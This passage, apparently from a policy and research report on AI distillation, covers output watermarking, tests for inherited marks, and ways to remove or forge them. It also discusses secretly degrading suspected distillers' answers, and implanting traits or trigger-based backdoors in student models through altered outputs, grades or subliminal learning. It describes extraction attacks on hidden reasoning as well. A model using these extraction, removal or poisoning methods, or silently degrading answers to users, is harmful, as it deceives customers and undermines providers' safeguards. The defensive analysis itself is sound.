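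The rate of false alarms in this test also depends on the key. Chang and colleagues tried 1,000 keys on text from 43 unmarked models, each at three temperatures. At a threshold of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of these cases, but the worst flagged about a quarter. If the differences between keys were due only to chance, the worst key would probably have flagged less than 14%. The provider would therefore have to check its key on models that cannot have trained on its text.

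Even with a good key, a provider that tested a hundred innocent models at a threshold of 1% should expect to flag one of them. Stronger evidence requires more decoys. Each decoy took 27 minutes on a GPU, so a p-value of one in a million would take about 450,000 GPU-hours, and more with a larger teacher.

### What Claude's watermark could show

The stated purpose of Claude's watermark was to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, not to catch distillers. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* quotes the rule, which since 2 August 2026 has required the outputs of generative AI to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. By December, it listed 19 marked models, including older ones.

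A test for the watermark can't confirm or refute the allegations in Anthropic's September report, because the exchanges Anthropic counted there took place between March and July, before it began marking text. The test could only help with text that distillers collected after the marking began.

Anthropic says neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. If so, a distiller with thousands of fake accounts, an ordinary customer and a vendor that logs and sells conversations all receive text with the same mark. If Anthropic finds the mark in a student, it can't tell from the mark which of them supplied the text. Researchers have designed watermarks that encode a user's identity, but using one would break Anthropic's assurance. Each account's mark would also appear in a smaller share of the student's training data, so it would be harder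 to detect.

Anthropic might still connect a student to accounts through its own records. It could test the student on answers it served to suspicious accounts, and then on similar answers it served to others. In the experiment with 5% marked data, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when 0.1% of the test text had been in the training data, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% had been. A much lower p-value on the first set of answers would therefore suggest that the student had trained on them. Sander and colleagues did not try this comparison. It would require stored answers and preferably the student's weights, and it could not rule out that the developer had bought the answers from someone else.

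It is also unclear how well Claude's mark passes into students, because Anthropic has not disclosed the length of its window. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for SynthID-Text in a million tokens written by a student. They found a very strong signal with a one-token window but did not detect one with two or three tokens. That failure was partly due to a weak test, since Chang and colleagues' test worked with three tokens.

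### Looking for the mark without the key

Anthropic offers its text detector to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers. An accused company without access might want to study the watermark from Claude's answers alone. Desyatirikov (2026) took this approach in *Watermark Claims Under Test* to try to find out whether Claude Fable 5.1's text was watermarked at all.

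The published test asks a model to repeat a sentence that ends in digits and then add one of four words, such as fruit names. A watermark should make the choice of word depend on the digits in the same way no matter how the sentence begins. The test detected SynthID-Text on a small open model after Desyatirikov had added it. It detected no watermark on Claude in any of ten setups.

One possible reason is that SynthID-Text doesn't apply the watermark for windows it has already used. If Claude's software also counts windows in the user's prompt, copying the digits from the prompt would turn off the watermark where the test measures it. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on the open model but could not tell whether Claude works this way.

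The redesigned test gave Fable a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without the spaces, so the model had to write windows that were not in the prompt. The share of answers naming Fable's favourite fruit now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. It varied by only 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 points for Sonnet 5, two Claude models that were unmarked at the time.

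However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some digits more often than others. This broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the planned verdict was "inconclusive". An unmarked Qwen model also varied by 59 points in a version of the test, so a large variation alone doesn't establish a watermark.

By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models as marked, and Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 12 to 47 points, with no refusals and a pattern much like Fable's. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence in the audit because both measurements come from the same model. The similar patterns suggest that the Claude models share keys. If they do, a mark found in a student would not show which Claude model the text came from. The audit was laborious and left Haiku 4.5's result unexplained,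 so an accused company has little hope of checking an accusation without the key.

### Removing an inherited mark

A distiller doesn't need the key to weaken a mark. Pan and colleagues, whose team included researchers working at Zhipu, one of the accused companies, tested several ways of doing so. They used Zhipu's own open model GLM-4-9b-chat as the teacher. In two of the methods, another model paraphrases the training text, either normally or in a way that avoids the words the watermark seems to favour. In the third, the distiller trains on the marked text as it is and counteracts the learned preferences while the student writes. The results for a green-list watermark with a one-token window were as follows:

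| Treatment | p-value on 30,000 tokens | Student's chat score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | – | 2.64 |
| Distillation, no removal | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Paraphrasing aimed at the watermark | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Correction while the student writes | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Paraphrasing aimed at the watermark removed it, along with most of what the student had gained from distillation. Correcting the student's output kept the gain and took less than four hours of preparation on eight GPUs, compared with more than thirty hours for either kind of paraphrasing.

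The correction seems to have left some of the mark, although Pan and colleagues describe it as thorough removal. Their p-value fell from 0.10 at 10,000 scored tokens to 0.03 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000. A small constant bias would produce about the same decline, so a test on several hundred thousand tokens might well have detected it.

A company that releases its weights would also gain less from this method. The correction is not part of the weights, so anyone who downloaded them would get a student that still carries the mark. Paraphrasing the traces before distillation has a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues found that it suppressed the mark in the student's text, but a test on the weights could still find it.

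Distillers may also weaken a watermark by using several teachers. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text with a green-list mark and text with SynthID-Text, the p-value for the green-list mark rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁹, and the p-value for SynthID-Text rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. With more teachers and the same total amount of text, detection became even harder, but the student performed about as well. This matters because the US agencies allege that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models. These results come from one teacher model and two students with 7 billion weights or fewer, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is uncertain.

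Some people want to remove the mark for reasons unrelated to distillation. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reported that the developer Guillaume Meyer had released a tool that he says removes the mark from Claude's text. He objects to Claude's watermarking method.

### Forging another model's mark

Someone can also use the preferences a student inherits to imitate the teacher's watermark. An and colleagues estimated these preferences by comparing a student before and after it was trained on marked text. They then steered an unmarked model towards the same preferences, so that a detector would attribute its writing to the teacher. They did not need the key or access to the teacher's probabilities.

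In the main experiments, the imitated teacher was Llama-3.1-8B and the forger used Llama-3.2-3B. The detector's threshold was supposed to flag 1% of unmarked texts:

| Watermark and type of text | Genuine text flagged | Forged text flagged | Unmarked text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, book reports | 75% | 70% | 9% |
| SynthID-Text, creative writing | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| SynthID-Text, book reports | – | 13% | 9% |

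For two of the three combinations, the detector flagged forged text almost as often as genuine text. Imitating models from other families also worked, but less well. With the same forger and a green-list watermark, the detector flagged about half of the forged creative writing. Forging SynthID-Text hardly worked on book reports. The detector also flagged far more unmarked text than it was meant to (last column), which makes the forgeries look somewhat more successful than they were.

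An and colleagues conclude that a watermark no longer reliably proves where a text came from. Their results cover fairly short texts from small models, and nobody is known to have forged Claude's mark. Even so, the possibility of forgery weakens the first claim in the table at the start of this section, because a positive test would show only that the training data contained text with the right pattern, not that the provider's model wrote it.

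### A watermark as evidence between states

If the US government accused a Chinese company of training its model on stolen Claude outputs and offered a watermark test as proof, the Chinese government could reply that somebody had forged watermarked text and planted it where the company would collect it. Doing this at a large enough scale would be difficult, because even the most sensitive test that works without a record of the training data needed a few percent of that data to be marked. But the test result alone would not rule out forgery, and to deny the charge, the Chinese government would only have to argue that it was possible.

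Beijing could also point out that Anthropic holds the key and can generate as much marked text as it likes without forging anything. Anyone with that text could train a copy of a Chinese open-weight model on it and present the copy as the original. To answer this objection, Anthropic would have to run the test on files that the Chinese company had published, and let others confirm that the tested files matched the published ones.

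Testing an older version of the same model would also help. A version finished before August 2026 could not have trained on marked Claude text, so the test should find no mark in it. If the mark appeared only in later versions, a badly chosen key would be a less likely explanation. Desyatirikov's audit got its best evidence from the same kind of before-and-after comparison. The comparison would not show whether the marked text came from deliberate distillation or from the web, because the amount of marked text on the web has also grown since August.

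Beijing might also suspect that the accuser had searched for a key that happened to fit the Chinese model. The provider could prevent this by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the key without revealing it, before that model came out. But independent experts would still need the key to repeat the test. If the provider made it public, anyone could forge or remove the watermark much more easily, and it would lose much of its value as a label for AI text in Europe. A neutral laboratory could hold the key instead, if Washington and Beijing could agree on one.

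## How would a provider decide who receives altered answers?

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised US AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". A provider that follows this advice has to decide which customers to suspect. It can watermark everyone's text because watermarking hardly affects quality, but a degraded answer is less useful to whoever reads it.

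### What the agencies recommend

The advisory's summary covers all "suspected" attempts. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a stricter standard, under which providers would alter only their answers to "high-confidence" malicious requests. A provider would still have to set a numerical threshold for high confidence, and that threshold determines how many honest customers receive altered answers.

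SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest altering answers in three ways: reducing the depth of reasoning, using alternative but correct lines of reasoning, and varying the style. All three could leave the final answer correct, so they are gentler than antidistillation sampling at its stronger settings.

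Summarising the reasoning or varying its style may do only limited harm to a student model. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Xu Chao (许超) reports Anthropic's finding that a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, almost nine points lower, but was still a capable programmer. Varying the style may achieve little, since heavy paraphrasing did not hurt the student in Jiang's tests, and a student can still learn from correct reasoning that is unusual.

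The agencies advise against telling suspected distillers about the change, because the distillers could then find a way around it. They say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, presumably because altered answers would spoil their measurements. This exception gives distillers a reason to pose as researchers, since any who succeeded would learn whether their answers were altered. Anthropic wrote in February that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups.

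### Signals of distillation

Providers can look at how customers use their accounts and at what they ask. The agencies and Anthropic describe several warning signs, but each one can have an innocent explanation:

| Signal | Why a distiller might produce it | Who else might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A new account immediately runs at its maximum usage | It replaces a banned account | A company moving an existing product from another provider |
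| Usage is very high for the price of the subscription | A team shares the account | One very heavy user |
| Several accounts share payment details and have coordinated timing | One operator is spreading its requests | Colleagues using a company card and the same software |
| Thousands of similar prompts cover one narrow topic | They produce training examples | A company processing its records, or a researcher running a benchmark |
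| Prompts ask for every step of the reasoning | The steps are valuable training data | A customer who has to check the answer |
| The account often switches between models | The distiller wants data from each | A developer comparing price and quality |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts that telling distillers from legitimate users is a serious difficulty. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) lists common distillation methods and notes that each also has benign uses. For example, researchers often have a strong model grade other models' answers and explain its criteria. A distiller can send the same request to collect the reasoning behind the grades.

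A provider can learn little from a single prompt. Anthropic published an approximation of one it had seen in distillation campaigns. The prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning. Any business might write this. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

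The volume on a single account can also look ordinary. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A per-account limit would miss a distiller who spreads requests this thinly, so the provider has to find links between accounts.

Resellers make those links harder to see. Anthropic describes proxy services that spread traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts, both on its own API and on cloud platforms. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that central systems route each request according to availability and quotas, and that operators remove identifying information.

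If the provider alters every answer on a reseller's account, some will go to people who only wanted cheaper access, or access they couldn't get otherwise. These people may be breaking the provider's rules, but they are not distilling. If the provider alters only some of the answers, it has to sort the requests by content, which is the weakest evidence of distillation.

Detecting suspicious accounts doesn't stop a distiller from using bought transcripts of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did. Those people used their accounts normally, so even a provider with a perfect detector would have given them unaltered answers.

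### How many honest customers would get altered answers?

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,000. The provider then alters answers for 950 distillers' accounts and 4,995 innocent ones, so only 16% of the affected accounts belong to distillers. The share is this low, even though the detector rarely flags an innocent account, because innocent accounts outnumber distillers' accounts 999 to 1.

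The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Innocent accounts with altered answers | Distillers with altered answers | Distillers' share of altered accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 950 | 90% |

The number of distillers matters too. If there were only 100 and the false-alarm rate were 0.5%, the detector would flag 95 distillers and almost 5,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

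A provider can reduce false alarms by requiring a second signal. Suppose half of the flagged distillers show it, but only 1% of the flagged innocent accounts do. Requiring both signals reduces the flagged innocent accounts from 4,995 to about 50, and the flagged distillers from 950 to 475. About 90% of the accounts that get altered answers now belong to distillers, but more than half of all distillers get unaltered answers. In practice, the second signal would probably help less, because an honest company with a large automated workload may trigger several signals at once.

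Anthropic has a much better detector for a narrower task. According to Xu Chao, it now uses a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The classifier has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. Few honest customers have reason to send such requests. But a distiller who collects good answers to ordinary questions sends the same kind of text as everybody else, so this low rate is weak evidence of how well Anthropic could recognise distillers in general.

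Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can affect many customers if it applies to each request. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Unlike a customer whose request is blocked, one who gets a subtly worse answer has no reason to rephrase the request or complain.

### What providers say they do

Anthropic said in February that it was working on ways to make its outputs less useful to distillers, but the measures it has since described mostly restrict access to Claude's reasoning. None of the measures in Xu Chao's account involves secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers.

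Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one check against distillers. The customer's software sends Claude's reasoning back as an encrypted block with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers could get Claude to print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. The API now returns an error unless the block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it.

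Honest developers also edit earlier messages, often to shorten a long conversation, and some have to change their software. They can have the API remove the affected blocks instead of returning an error. The API then reports which blocks it removed, but Claude may use many more tokens because it no longer has its earlier reasoning.

For several models, Anthropic applied this rule only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to every API account, so Anthropic doesn't need to judge who is a distiller when applying it to those models.

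On some Anthropic models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it. If another account sends the block, the API drops it without returning an error, and the next answer may be slower and use more tokens. Anthropic has published this rule, though, and it applies to everyone.

Anthropic also imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Xu Chao reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

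Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that its new methods have reduced the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the figure more precisely, as a 10- to 100-fold fall in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The figure therefore covers reasoning and not necessarily ordinary answers. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't notice, so the true reduction is smaller if distillers have switched to methods it doesn't recognise.

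OpenAI also protects its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract it that began in the first week of July. As in the attacks on Claude, the operators manipulated their exchanges with the model to get at the hidden text. They did not break the encryption or get into a database. OpenAI says it disrupted the campaign and is strengthening its defences.

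Google shares the two companies' concern that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities, according to Reuters. Anthropic has urged other developers and platforms to build their own defences, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

These public descriptions don't establish whether any provider already secretly alters suspects' answers. A provider that followed the agencies' advice would have good reason not to announce which accounts it had chosen or what it had changed.

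### Altering everyone's answers, altering suspects' answers, or blocking

A provider that wants to do more than protect its reasoning traces has three main choices:

| Choice | Cost to the provider | What a distiller can find out | Harm to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter everyone's answers | Extra computation on all traffic and a slightly worse product | That answers have changed, but new accounts don't help | Small for each customer, but everyone is affected |
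| Alter suspects' answers | A detector, and extra computation only for suspects | Nothing at first, though it can compare accounts | Possibly large, for a few people who don't know about it |
| Block suspects | A detector, lost revenue and appeals | Which accounts the provider has caught | Loss of service, which they can see and contest |

Altering everyone's answers is the only one of the three options that also affects distillers who buy other people's transcripts, but it requires a very mild method. Ma and colleagues argue that altered answers must stay highly functional and the changes must be hard for the student model's developer to spot and remove. With antidistillation sampling, even a very mild alteration would require the full extra computation for every customer's answers.

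If each of the million accounts in the earlier example asks 100 questions, and altering everyone's answers lowers accuracy by one point, honest customers get about 999,000 additional wrong answers. If the provider instead lowers accuracy by ten points for flagged accounts only, the 4,995 honest customers flagged by mistake get about 50,000 in total. Altering only flagged accounts' answers therefore gives honest customers about a twentieth as many additional wrong answers overall, but each wrongly flagged customer gets ten instead of one.

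Distillers come back after they are blocked. Anthropic says that when it bans one of a proxy network's accounts, a new one takes its place. The agencies report that distillers' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law and policy, argues that companies' technical defences have not changed the underlying incentives and won't deter Chinese labs. But a defence that deters no one can still be worth having if it makes each token more expensive, as fast bans, tighter limits and charges for blocked requests do.

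Blocking suspected distillers also loses a provider more immediate revenue than secretly altering their answers. Anthropic told customers and competitors in October that turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens, had cost it meaningful revenue. It acknowledged that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing, because distillers pay for access. A provider that blocks too many customers loses their payments and hears their complaints. If it secretly altered their answers instead, it could keep charging them and would lose little immediate revenue by flagging too many.

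### Secrecy and the duty to customers

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that the agencies are advising companies to quietly give users worse service without proving they did anything wrong. A wrongly flagged customer pays for one product, gets another, and has no way to know. If a software company builds a product on the altered answers, its users may also get worse results, and the company may blame its own code. SecureWorld adds that because the advisory is public, any honest heavy user might wonder whether they are getting altered answers.

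In the United States, this practice could conflict with Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers, even by omission, about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

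A provider that advertises a particular model and secretly serves some buyers a weaker version would have trouble passing the deception test, because those buyers are paying for quality. The result of the unfairness test is less clear. Customers can't avoid a change they don't know about, but the provider could argue that each loss is small and that stopping distillation has wider benefits. The provider may have a good contractual defence against a real distiller, who broke the terms first, but that defence doesn't work against a customer who broke no rule. Advice from security agencies does not exempt a company from the Act.

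The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans misleading omissions, but it protects only consumers. It would apply more readily to a person with a chat subscription than to a company using the API, which would have to rely mainly on its contract and national law.

A provider could reduce the legal risk by stating prominently in its terms that it may alter answers to accounts it suspects of distillation. Customers would then know this could happen, and the provider would not have to notify each suspect. It could also let customers request a review, but distillers could use reviews to find out which of their accounts the provider had flagged. A vague sentence deep in a long contract might not satisfy the FTC.

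The main argument for secrecy is that a blocked distiller knows at once that it needs a new account, while one that receives altered answers may keep paying for them and training on them for weeks. The advantage lasts only until the distiller notices, and the agencies say the Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures".

In a simple version of such a test, the distiller would send the same questions, with known answers, through two groups of accounts. Suppose one group gets normal answers that are 90% correct, and the other gets altered answers that are 85% correct. By a standard formula, the distiller would need about 700 questions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the altered answers were 89% correct, the distiller would need about 15,000 per group. Both numbers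 are small compared with the millions of exchanges in the alleged campaigns.

The test requires some accounts that the provider hasn't flagged, or answers saved from before the alteration began. A distiller with thousands of accounts would probably have both, since even the detector in the example misses 5% of distillers. If the changes don't affect accuracy, the distiller could detect shorter reasoning by comparing answer lengths, and subtler changes by training a small student on each group's answers and comparing the results.

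An ordinary customer is much less likely to run such tests, because it usually has one account, no reason to suspect anything and no unaltered answers to compare with. Customers flagged by mistake may therefore take longer than distillers to discover that their answers are being altered.

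## Could altered outputs implant a chosen trait in the student?

A provider that sends altered answers to suspected distillers could also try to use them to give the student a trait. The argument that this would work runs as follows:

1. A provider can choose outputs by their predicted effect on a student.
2. The effect doesn't have to be a loss of skill.
3. Students sometimes acquire traits from a teacher's outputs that their developers neither wanted nor noticed.
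4. Therefore, a provider could choose outputs that give a student a particular trait.

Experiments so far support all three premises, but mostly separately. The conclusion requires all three to hold for the same trait in the same student.

### Using the proxy student to leave a mark

Antidistillation sampling chooses tokens by their estimated effect on a proxy student. Xu and colleagues use the same approach for a different purpose. Their method, antidistillation fingerprinting, favours tokens that should make the student more likely to follow a watermark's green lists. This leaves a stronger mark on the student than an ordinary green-list watermark would.

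Let S be the green list at some position, and qᵢ the proxy's probability for token i. The proxy's chance of writing a green token is the sum of qᵢ over S. Call it L. The provider wants to raise this chance in the student, but computing the exact effect of training on every candidate token would be slow, because the green list changes at every position and the gradient changes with it. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that training moves every token's logit equally easily and independently of the others. The bonus for token t then simplifies to

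Δ(t) = qₜ(1 − L) if t is green, and −qₜL if t is red

Suppose the proxy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B and C are green. L is 0.4, so the bonuses are −0.24 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.06 for C. An ordinary green-list watermark would give B and C the same bonus, but fingerprinting gives B three times as much because raising the logit of a plausible token shifts more probability than raising that of an unlikely one.

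Xu and colleagues used the same teacher and proxy as the original antidistillation experiments. On GSM8K, at equal teacher accuracy, fingerprinting lowered the p-value on the student from 0.09 to 0.01. They also trained 100 students on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. In the hardest test, the student came from a different family than the proxy, and the provider had neither the student's weights nor its exact training data. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, fingerprinting detected 55% of the marked ones, compared with 24% for the ordinary green list.

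The teacher's accuracy was much lower in that test, at 67%, than the 89% Ma and colleagues measured for the same teacher without any alteration. Xu and colleagues expect providers to use the method only on traffic they suspect of distillation, so a student might train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. When only a small share of the text was marked, neither method left much of a mark in the student.

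Fingerprinting is good evidence that the effect of altered outputs on a student need not be a loss of skill. When the proxy and the student were the same model, even a strong mark barely lowered the student's accuracy. But the shortcut in the fingerprinting formula works only because the goal concerns the same position where the teacher is choosing a token. A preference that appears in an unrelated conversation has no green list at that position. The original antidistillation formula accepts any loss, so a provider could in principle use a measure of such a preference, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

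### Marks made of behaviour

A mark can also be a visible behaviour in the student. Ma and colleagues also used trace rewriting, their method for weakening students, to teach students a secret association between a trigger and a fixed response. The rewriting model inserted the association into 10% of the traces. To test a suspect, the provider asks it questions containing the trigger and checks for the response. This is technically a backdoor, though a harmless one, because the behaviour depends on a trigger.

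The teacher came from the Qwen family, and two of the three students were Llama models. Ma and colleagues ran 100 trials for each student and number of questions:

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

An ordinary green-list watermark on all the traces went undetected in both Llama students with 20 questions. A green-list test usually needs many thousands of tokens, whereas a distinctive response to a trigger is obvious almost at once. Ma and colleagues also tried filtering the traces, paraphrasing them and using a training method meant to remove statistical watermarks. The signature remained detectable each time, and the student got worse at maths. But the simulated distiller did not know what the signature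 looked like.

This result comes closest, of all those on marking, to implanting a chosen trait. The provider chose a specific behaviour, and students from another model family acquired it from the teacher's outputs alone. However, the traces contained the association as text, so the students learned it as they learn anything else in their training data. They also had to reproduce only a short response to a cue.

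### Habits learned from grades

A distiller that uses the provider's model only to grade its student's attempts receives no text to learn from. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the grades themselves could pass on a habit. They chose features of an answer that have two acceptable forms. Some concerned presentation, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and others concerned strategy, such as solving a programming problem top-down or bottom-up.

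The grading model first scores an answer from 0 to 100. If the score is at least 60 and the answer clearly shows one of the two forms, the grader adds 5 points for the preferred form or subtracts 5 for the other. The student's developer sees only the final number. If two programs both deserve 80 but use different forms, they get 85 and 75. RL compares the student's attempts at the same question, so this gap repeatedly pushes the student towards the preferred form. The adjustment can't reverse the order of two answers whose original scores differ by more than 10.

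Li and colleagues explain the accumulation with a simplified model of RL, in which the student maximises its reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If β is the weight on that penalty, the adjustment multiplies the odds of the preferred program over the other by exp(10/β), or about 2.7 when β is 10. The formula is only a rough guide because the RL method in the experiments also rescales the rewards.

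The experiments measured how much more often correct answers took the preferred form than they did in a student trained on ordinary grades:

| What the grades favoured | Students | Increase in the preferred form |
|---|---|---|
| One habit of presentation | Llama-3-8B | 17.7 to 64.9 points |
| One habit of presentation | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 6.0 to 11.8 points |
| Four habits of presentation at once | The same two, with three graders each | 7.6 to 11.4 points |
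| Four solution strategies at once | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with three graders | 12.4 to 15.4 points |

The students' skills hardly changed. In the tests of single habits, the adjusted grades changed task scores by between −0.3 and +2.1 points. The strategies also carried over to problems from other collections, with increases of 14.8 to 19.1 points on code and 8.9 to 11.6 on maths. The provider chose these strategies, and a preferred way of solving problems is more fully a trait than a watermark's scattered word preferences.

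However, RL can only reward what the student sometimes does, so a student that never tried a strategy would never earn the extra points for it. All the students in the experiments could already write both kinds of quotation marks. The marked grader also supplied all the rewards, whereas a distiller can check maths and code automatically. A distiller would depend more on a grader for writing or advice, but the experiments did not cover these.

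### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The signature and the graded habits both depend on something that a careful observer could see in the training material or the rewards. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their best-known experiment:

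1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every continuation that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about the animal.
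5. They ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In one set of runs with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Preferences for cats, eagles and owls also passed to the student, but a preference for dolphins did not. Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent effects with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistent ones with open models.

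Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), if a student starts from the teacher's original weights, training on the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its answers to number questions depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on a alone. The teacher is a copy of the student in which a is 1 higher, so its number answers are 1 higher too. Training the student to match those numbers pushes a and b up equally, until each has risen by 0.5. The student gains half of the teacher's extra preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers.

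The same reasoning works with any number of weights. Let v be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be the matrix that says how the outputs change with the weights. For a small v, the outputs differ by about Jv. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student along JᵀJv, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The inner product of that step with v is

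⟨v, JᵀJv⟩ = ‖Jv‖²

which is never negative. So a small step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. This doesn't guarantee that the student gets any particular trait, or much of it. It also assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs, which an API customer normally doesn't.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait inside the models. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts in the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They also found that fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers builds a similar vector into the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

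This account also predicts which traits will pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to Qwen's activations did not make it prefer those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences either. So a provider could not implant just any trait, even if the teacher and student were copies of one model.

The signal also seems to occur in only a few places in the text. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced it to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly removed the effect.

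Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained only LoRA's small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all 160 million weights of a model. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, argues that it appears with any number of added weights if the other settings are suitable. These results suggest that the effect is real but sensitive to choices that the distiller makes and the provider can't see.

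### Transfer between different models

Competitors normally train their own base models, the general models that they later fine-tune, so a distiller's student will rarely start from the provider's weights. In the toy example, a different model's number answers might depend on weights unrelated to owls, and then the student would not pick up the preference. Cloud and colleagues failed to transfer traits between most differing base models. Blank and colleagues offer a similar explanation in terms of steering vectors. They suggest that different models represent the same concept in different ways.

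Tang and colleagues have since shown that transfer between different models is possible but usually weak. They trained many students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers. Pythia and OLMo are two families of open models:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain among those students |
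|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

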